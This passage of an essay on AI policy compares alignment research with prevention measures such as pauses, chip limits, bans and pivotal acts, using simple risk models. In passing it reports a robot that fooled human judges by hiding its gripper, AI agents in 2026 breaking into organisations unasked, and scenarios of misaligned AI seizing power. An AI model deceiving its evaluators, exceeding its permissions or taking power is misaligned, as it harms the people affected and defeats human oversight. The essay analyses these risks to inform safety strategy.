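where *h* is the danger of using a model at the current level of capability, *k* is the danger of training a stronger one, *v* is how fast capability is rising, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In the main scenario, *S* grows by 0.086 a month. Each month of delay therefore makes all the later danger about 8% smaller, but it also adds a month of exposure to current models.

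At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the companies first paused for 12 months and bought no new chips, the risk would fall to about 39%, not counting any danger during the pause. It would fall only to 56% if alignment researchers were half as productive in those months, and would stay at 75% if they learned nothing.

These numbers aren't evidence that a pause would work, because Gan did not measure how productive safety research is. Gan set that value at 0.086 so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, a target from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, requiring every company to use 25% of its compute for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. A shared limit on the pace of research lowers the risk to 4.1% by stretching the transition to 69 months, but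 only because safety research continues throughout.

Some evidence from real systems suggests that researchers could use extra time well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 took over the later training of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model nearly matched the released version's score of 72% on an alignment test called Petri. But the training addressed failures that people already knew how to describe and test for. The paper also warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

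### Faster progress towards dangerous AI

Guest and colleagues strongly support alignment research, but they worry that it can speed up AI development more than it improves safety. Alignment makes a system more useful, so its developer can earn more from it and spend the extra income on a more capable successor.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. RLHF can make a model both better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Google reportedly declared a "code red" in response and put far more effort into AI products.

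People disagree about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. A commenter replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT did as much to advance AI as $10 billion of investment.

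That was 2 to 5% of the critic's estimate of total AI investment. Christiano said he could probably accept the figure, and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, which would make the speedup three to ten weeks. A ten-week speedup would more than cancel a delay like Anthropic's.

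Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, offers a rough comparison. It was erratic and sometimes hostile, and the critic argued that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and ended up with a product it could not sell. If so, RLHF mattered a great deal commercially, though the critic was an outsider guessing at how Sydney was trained. There is good evidence that alignment techniques make products more useful, but the estimates of how much time was lost because of them are guesses.

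Critch argues more generally in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that advances in safety and alignment nearly always shorten the time to AGI, because companies immediately use them to release products and build better tools for their own staff. He doesn't think this is always bad, since reaching AGI sooner could leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later.

Christiano answers this kind of argument by saying that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should contribute little by accident. His "wild guess" is that his own work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Guest and colleagues also expect accidental discoveries to add little, though they cite one team that credited interpretability research with making its work on longer inputs possible.

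Critch and Christiano could both be right, because nearly every advance might shorten the time available slightly. An advance is worth having if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. For example, one that brings a working alignment method two months closer is worth having even if it also brings the first dangerous system two weeks closer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers report their effect on general capabilities alongside their safety results, and show that safety improved more than it would have anyway.

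Warnings about AI can also draw people into building it. Guest and colleagues point out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of concern about the risks.

### False reassurance

Alignment work can make a system look safer than it is. In one experiment that Guest and colleagues cite, people judged from video whether a robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

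They also worry that if a method works on today's models, society will conclude that AI is safe in general, and governments will then do less about future models. They suggest the world may have benefited from Microsoft not training Sydney better, because Sydney's behaviour alerted many people to the problem without doing much harm. Christiano doubts that leaving such faults in place helps. He expects companies without RLHF to hide them with cruder fixes, and he notes that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study what goes wrong.

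The robot shows that a system can fool the people judging it, but the claim that this has a wider effect on public policy is only an argument. Outside auditors would help with both problems, especially if researchers also said whether they expected their methods to work on more capable models.

Prevention work can also give people false reassurance. In Gan's model, the White House Accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. If legislators treated the accord as a solution, they might not pass a stronger law.

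### The dangerous valley

Making a system safer can lead its developer to release it while it is still too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. In the earlier example, the developer gained 10 from a release, but in a disaster it would lose 100 and everyone together would lose 10,000. In the table, which uses those figures, the chance of disaster falls as alignment improves.

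| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result from a release | Does it release? | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | No | 0 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −490 |
| 1% | +9 | Yes | −90 |
| 0.05% | +9.95 | Yes | +5 |

Research that lowers the risk from 20% to 5% leaves everyone worse off, because the developer then releases a system it would otherwise have withheld. Further research can fix this by lowering the risk more, and so can a regulator that blocks releases with a risk above 0.1%. But the regulator would need a way to measure the risk.

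The valley is a problem only for a developer cautious enough to hold back at 20%. A careless developer would release the system anyway, with an expected loss to everyone of 1,990, so any improvement in the system's alignment helps.

Guest and colleagues base their argument for the valley on incentives rather than a documented case, and a real case would be hard to recognise. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after tightening its controls. A developer in the valley would do this, but so would one whose system had become safe enough for everyone. Telling the two apart would require a reliable estimate of the remaining risk.

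A developer may also use better alignment to build more powerful AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which doing so can cancel the entire benefit of an alignment breakthrough.

A simpler version with one developer shows how. Suppose a system with performance *x* earns its developer *x* if all goes well and nothing after a disaster, and the chance of disaster is *c* × *x*. Better alignment means a smaller *c*. The developer expects

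*x*(1 − *cx*)

which is highest when *x* = 1/(2*c*). At that point the chance of disaster is always 50%, because a developer that halves *c* also doubles *x*. The risk falls only once the developer reaches the limit of what it can build, which is 10 in this table:

| *c* | Performance the developer chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.025 | 10 | 25% |
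| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |

Trager and colleagues' model adds competition, which usually makes the problem worse. Small safety improvements may then have no benefit, though large ones still help. Modeling Cooperation considers an improvement very unlikely to increase total risk.

Psychologists and economists call this behaviour risk compensation, and there is evidence for it outside AI. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a review published in 2000 found it in some settings but not others. The effect depended on how visible the safety measure was, how well people thought it worked, whether they had a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. An AI developer knows its own safeguards, decides how capable its next model will be, and has a commercial reason to make it more capable. Some compensation therefore seems likely, though most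 of the research concerns injuries and health.

### Misalignment and misuse

A well-aligned system can be dangerous if the people it serves have bad aims. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. Jha and colleagues warn that censors could also use alignment methods. They still oppose stopping alignment research, partly because of reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and partly because misaligned systems will do more damage as they act more independently.

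Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that there is a general tradeoff between the risks of misalignment and misuse. They consider an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If it is misaligned, it may seize power, because power is useful for almost any aim, but if it does what a particular group wants, that group could use it to dominate everyone else.

They think the tradeoff may be avoidable. If an AGI were aligned with everyone whose interests matter, there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over but too unreliable to carry out a dictator's long-term plan. Conversely, a system might be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack but still liable to take over later.

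In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many current methods to increase the risk of misuse, because anyone able to train a model can use RLHF to give it almost any aim. The developers of constitutional AI, a version of RLHF in which a model gives the feedback, acknowledged that their method makes harmful systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less worried about research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, because it doesn't directly change the model's aims.

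The evidence for ordinary misuse is strong. Users regularly get around safeguards, and anyone with a model's weights could largely remove them for a few hundred dollars, according to research that Guest and colleagues cite. The claim that such misuse could lead to a worldwide catastrophe is speculative, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge.

They favour social measures because many of these should reduce both risks. Slowing a race gives every developer more time to prevent accidents and misuse. Outside risk assessments and liability for damage also apply whether a system disobeys its operators or follows their harmful instructions. More money for alignment research, by contrast, could reduce the risk of a takeover while increasing the risk of misuse.

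They admit that publishing a model's weights may be an exception, since it gives more people the chance to misuse the model but also stops a few organisations from holding all the power. Much prevention work raises the same concern about concentrated power. Licences and limits on chips leave fewer organisations in control of powerful AI, so they could reduce the danger from misaligned systems but give the remaining developers more power to misuse aligned ones.

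### How slowing AI down can backfire

A rule that binds only careful developers can change who finishes first. Suppose a careful developer is 20 months from a dangerous system and has a 10% chance of getting alignment wrong, while a careless one is 24 months away and has a 40% chance. If a law delays the careful developer by a year, the first system arrives four months later, but it comes from the careless developer.

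The careless developer would have finished in month 24 with or without the law. Putting the careful developer second therefore does harm only if it could have used its four-month lead to protect everyone else, perhaps by strengthening defences or convincing governments to act.

In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a much more careful developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often be harmful. Under many assumptions, it is better to subsidise the less careful developer, because the more careful one gives up less safety to compete.

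We don't yet know, from theory or from the pauses of 2026, how rivals respond to restraint. In Gan's main scenario, they slow down partway when one company does, but they could respond differently if the prize were different. Political support may also be hard to keep. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A law that seemed to help China might be repealed before it did much good.

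Prevention work can also hinder alignment research. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies or need access to those companies' newest models, and they could lose that access because of a campaign hostile to the companies. I have seen no measurement of this effect.

AI research could speed up sharply after a long pause if developers kept buying chips during it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause, companies would resume at double speed and complete the transition in about 11 months instead of 18, finishing only about five months later than if they had never paused.

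The pause would still make AI safer in this model, because developers would reach every level of capability with at least five more months of safety knowledge. But the danger of training in the model depends only on how far capability rises, not on how quickly. If rapid change is itself dangerous, because inspectors and legislators can't keep up, the benefit would be smaller and might disappear. Limiting chips as well as training would reduce the jump.

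Christiano used a similar argument against holding back RLHF. He thought doing so would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, invest less at first, and then spend much more once they realised their mistake. A commenter replied that it would be better if people then agreed not to rush. No AI pause has lasted long enough to show which of them is right.

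## Whether success at one task makes the other unnecessary

Success at one task could in principle make the other unnecessary, but it would have to go far beyond what today's alignment methods or laws provide. If the first very capable AI system were aligned, its developer might use it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Alternatively, if a ban on very capable systems held forever, nobody would need to know how to align them.

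### Using the first aligned system to stop the others

Company A's aligned system does nothing about company B's misaligned one unless someone uses it for that purpose. In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a guardian AI that would protect people from any dangerous AI that came later. Many ways of making an AI safe would also make it a poor guardian. If its developer had limited its abilities, an unrestricted system could outwit it. A system that only answers questions can't defend anything, and one sealed off from the world can't stop a rival system from stealing nuclear launch codes.

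Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives two tests for any proposed alternative to aligned AI. The alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest kind of alignment that would make a decisive difference, and its success must open a clear path to a good future. One proposal is to seal an AI so tightly that people learn only whether it has proved a particular theorem. This might be perfectly safe, but it fails the second test because nobody has thought of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

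A guardian would have to carry out what is usually called a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone from later building a catastrophic AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that leads to a good future, and a black ace is one that leads to disaster. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Dealing the cards 1% more slowly would not be pivotal either.

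Some pivotal acts, in Arbital's sense, would not stop other developers. In one example, an AI works out how to copy the brains of fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster. Each could then do more than 800 years of alignment research in a month. Rivals could keep building AI, but the researchers would probably solve alignment first. Arbital treats a world government that monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, even though it would do more to restrain other developers.

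MIRI (2017), then led by Nate Soares, explained where such an act might fit in a longer sequence of events. MIRI wanted to end what it called the acute risk period, the time during which AGI or another technology could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It reasoned backwards from a good future:

- People need a long, stable period to work out what future they want, because an irreversible decision made in a hurry would probably be catastrophic.
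- Before that, someone has to end the acute risk period.
- Ending it probably takes a new technology, which an AGI could develop by doing a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
- The AGI should be aligned and have only the abilities those tasks require, since extra abilities make alignment harder.
- Its developer must be trustworthy, keep its work secure, understand how the system solves problems, and have enough of a lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.

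A follow-up, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, says that this was the least surprising route to a good outcome and that MIRI did not plan to build AGI itself. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions for the developer.

On this view, someone still has to stop the other developers, and would use an aligned AI to do it. The argument also depends on how far ahead the developer is. A developer with the lead OpenAI had in spring 2026 would have about ten weeks to finish its safety work and then stop every rival in the world.

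### Critch's objections to pivotal acts

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he doesn't think the first developer should therefore use its AGI to destroy its rivals' hardware. Well before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems it can show to influential outsiders. They can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

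Critch thinks even planning a pivotal act does harm. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will tolerate sabotage or threats. Other institutions will be reluctant to work with it, and its own staff may stop trusting each other. Once the company has a powerful system, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it. Rivals who learn of the plan from former employees will fear an attack and take more risks to build AGI first.

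The race model described earlier illustrates how much this fear could matter. With a lead of 0.2, raising the enmity between two teams from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the risk of disaster from 60% to 75%.

Critch wants humanity to have ways of shutting down runaway AI, such as devices that disable chips with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that several governments and companies could design, build and install the devices in their own jurisdictions. He calls this a pivotal process and thinks it would be safer than a single company acting alone, though it requires far more coordination.

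A reply to that post distinguishes two meanings of "safer". If everyone refuses to attempt a pivotal act, such an act is less likely to cause a disaster, but a disaster from some other source may become more likely. According to the reply, careful projects will probably be slower than careless ones, so any step that isn't essential for alignment could leave them too little time.

Critics also doubt that demonstrations would persuade governments. Research that makes viruses more dangerous has frightened people for years, but it is still not banned worldwide. In 2026, the US government announced the White House Accord and the incident channel with China within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore seem willing to get involved, but neither measure would stop company B.

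One contributor to *Pivotal acts means something specific* would stop using the term "pivotal act" because it encourages people to look for heroic actions. The contributor argues that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

### If nobody carries out a pivotal act

Seth Herd worries about what happens if alignment succeeds and nobody stops the other projects. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them, partly because this looks easier than giving an AI good values, and partly because people in charge of AGI projects like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to disable every rival's chips with tiny robots. It would have to hack into other projects and then monitor the world for new ones. That might fail or lead to nuclear war.

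If an AGI's owners decide not to try to stop others from building their own, more and more groups will get an AGI that can improve itself. Any of them could order theirs to hide, grow stronger and attack. Herd thinks the first attacker would probably win, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once, with a growing number of players.

The chance of avoiding an attack falls sharply as the number of groups grows. Suppose each group has a 0.5% chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others. The chance of 30 years without an attack is then 64% with three groups, 26% with nine (the number of countries that have nuclear weapons), and less than one in a million with 100.

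A commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attack wins, the commenter reasoned, the attacker can prevent anyone from building another AGI, so a pivotal act can't have been that difficult. Herd replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people would put it off, while someone more ruthless might not.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the AGI's benefits.

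In Herd's main scenario, the AGIs do what their owners want, and the danger is misuse. The scenario shows that solving alignment might not make the world safe, but it is weaker evidence that someone would build a misaligned system, because at least one of the many owners would also have to get alignment wrong.

### Whether aligned systems could contain misaligned ones

More optimistic people think no pivotal act would be necessary. If most powerful systems are aligned, they will have far more computing power, money and equipment than a misaligned newcomer. They could find security flaws before the newcomer does, detect new diseases early and deny it the resources it needs to grow.

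Suppose that the aligned systems have *R* times the newcomer's resources but lose a fraction *t* of their effectiveness to the alignment tax. If it takes *d* units of defence to stop one unit of attack, they can contain the newcomer when

*R*(1 − *t*) > *d*

With 50 times the resources and a 20% alignment tax, they hold out as long as *d* is below 40. A moderate tax therefore doesn't make this plan fail, though Dynomight is right that it would if the two sides had equal resources.

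The value of *d* is harder to know, and it probably differs between kinds of attack. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone, but protecting billions of people from a new virus could cost vastly more than releasing it. Dynomight compares the problem to defending against nuclear weapons by spreading people out. If Americans were spread evenly across the country, the largest US warhead would severely damage an area with only about 1,200 people, but the country would have to give up its cities. A clever AI could also choose an attack that nobody had prepared for.

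Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, so defenders can notice a misaligned attack, though in that case the agents had already broken in.

Containment also works better with some prevention. Limits on chips would keep *R* high by making it harder for a careless developer to build a large system. Without those limits, a careless frontier company could start with nearly as many resources as a careful one.

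### A ban that never ends

Some people argue for relying on prevention because they doubt that anyone will carry out a pivotal act. Critch reported in 2022 that the leading developers did not seem to favour pivotal acts. If that is still true, the argument goes, only regulation can keep careless developers from building a catastrophic system, and the rules would be almost the same whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Alignment would still be valuable because aligned AI could cure diseases and make people richer, but companies could pay for alignment research and would have to prove that their systems were safe.

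MIRI has shifted its priority from aligning AI to stopping others from building it. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and it turned to alignment around 2003. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they won't do that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop AI development later.

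But MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and would consider it an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky think people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then have those smarter humans work on alignment. Alignment research would still be necessary under their plan, but it would happen later.

A permanent ban would remove the need for alignment, at least for the kinds of AI it covered, but it would be hard to make a ban last. The table shows how likely a ban is to survive for 50 and 100 years, given a constant chance of collapse each year. The last column assumes that researchers keep working during the ban and have a 5% chance each year of solving alignment.

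| Chance of collapse each year | Ban survives 50 years | Ban survives 100 years | Alignment comes before the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 83% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 50% |

The last column is approximately *g*/(*g* + *f*), where *g* is the yearly chance of solving alignment and *f* is the yearly chance of collapse. A ban with a 1% chance of collapse each year is a poor substitute for alignment, because it will probably fail within a century. It is much better for giving researchers time. However, the 5% figure is invented, and developers would still have to adopt whatever the researchers found.

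Critics of a permanent AI ban also worry about what it would take to enforce. Dynomight describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone discovers how to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. To survive, the world might need a government that watched everyone all the time. The critics fear that a government with such powers could use them against its opponents, and that nobody could remove it. Supporters reply that ordinary people would keep their freedoms and only some companies and researchers would have to give anything up.

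Both could be right at different times, because how much surveillance is needed depends on how much hardware it takes to train a dangerous system. Suppose again that it takes 10²⁷ operations today. A home computer with a good graphics card might perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then in about 12 years such a computer could train a dangerous system with a year of computing. If a ban on research slows this so that methods become only 1.5 times as efficient each year, it would take about 31 years to reach that point. Better home computers would shorten both periods.

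Inspectors enforcing a ban could concentrate on data centres and chip factories for the first decade or so. After that, they would have to watch people's homes or suppress research much more thoroughly. A temporary ban could avoid the worst of this surveillance, but only if something, most obviously alignment, makes it safe to lift the ban in time.

### How the answer changes where effort should go

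A commenter on Critch's 2022 post says that a plan with less technical ability behind it needs more political ability, and vice versa. Someone who could build an aligned, all-powerful AI in a basement wouldn't need any political support, and someone who ruled the world wouldn't need any technical skill. The commenter considers both cases implausible, so a realistic plan needs some of each ability.

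Which task deserves the next hour of work can depend on whether both must succeed or either is enough. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of success (*a*) and prevention has a 10% chance (*p*). If both are necessary, the chance of avoiding disaster is *a* × *p*. If either is enough, it is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). The table shows how the chance of avoiding disaster changes if extra effort adds five percentage points to *a* or *p*.

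| | Both are necessary | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 3% | 37% |
| Five points more for alignment | 3.5% (+0.5) | 41.5% (+4.5) |
| Five points more for prevention | 4.5% (+1.5) | 40.5% (+3.5) |

If both tasks must succeed, it is better to work on prevention, because a gain in prevention helps whenever alignment succeeds, which is 30% of the time, while a gain in alignment helps only in the 10% of cases where prevention succeeds. If success at either task is enough, it is better to work on alignment, because a gain in alignment helps when prevention fails, which is 90% of the time, while a gain in prevention helps only in the 70% of cases where alignment fails.

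Someone may be unsure whether both tasks must succeed or one is enough. If they think it more likely that both must succeed, they should work on the task with the lower chance of success, and if they think it more likely that one is enough, on the task with the higher chance.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The two tasks succeed or fail independently.
- Five more points cost the same amount of effort for either task.
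- Each task succeeds completely or not at all.
- Work on one task has no side effects on the other.

The answer can change with these assumptions. If both tasks are necessary, prevention is still the better choice as long as the effort that would add five percentage points to alignment's chance of success would add at least 1.7 points to prevention's. The two chances are also unlikely to be independent, since a successful delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment. If a delay raised alignment's chance from 30% to 60%, adding five points to prevention's chance would raise the chance that both succeed by 3 points instead of 1.5.

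Success at one task makes the other unnecessary only if that success is very strong, such as an aligned system that can stop or contain every dangerous rival, or a ban that never fails. With more modest success at alignment, company B could still continue, and a weaker ban would eventually end. Both tasks therefore look necessary for the kinds of success that people are more likely to achieve, which favours prevention if it really is less likely to succeed.

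### The dispute over people and money

*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a post by the pseudonymous author sammyboiz, makes a more practical case for moving people to prevention. (EAs are effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good.) It argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders often can't study the newest models, and that a company may ignore a safeguard that takes time and effort. The post recommends campaigning for an international pause.

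One commenter replied that alignment had turned out to be easier than people expected in about 2015. Language models could reason, make simple plans and explain what shutting them down would mean, yet they generally followed instructions and did not resist shutdown. The commenter still wanted governance work, but thought its purpose should depend on how hard alignment is. Governance should make it possible to delay developers until they solve alignment if it is hard, and should focus more on misuse and war if it is easy. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations without anyone asking them to, which weakens the commenter's evidence.

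The best recent count of people suggests the field was already fairly evenly divided. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical safety, which includes policy and campaigning. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Some of the increase comes from counting more organisations.

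These figures are rough. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. A commenter noticed that the numbers for earlier years kept rising in later versions, and suggested the 2025 count might be 50 to 100% too low.

The technical and non-technical categories also don't match alignment and prevention. The technical total includes 100 people at METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, all of which evaluate AI models. If their work counts as prevention, alignment has about 500 people and prevention becomes the larger group, with about 600. The non-technical total includes 20 people who work on governance at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom may deal mainly with their own company's systems.

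These numbers have probably changed a great deal since. The count included only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, but the transfers Anthropic announced in November 2026 involve well over 100 people. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is also more than doubling its AI safety donations in 2026. Macroscopic is more than tripling its own, and Longview seems to have tripled its donations already. These totals cover AI safety as a whole, so they don't show whether the new money favours alignment or prevention.

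People can't always move between the tasks as easily as money can. A mathematician who is good at alignment theory may be a poor lobbyist, and readers of MIRI's 2024 update asked whether a research organisation could succeed in policy. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was what MIRI did best, and wanted more of it to support regulation, for example by working out how safety standards could use reliable measurements. That would let alignment researchers do prevention work without becoming campaigners.
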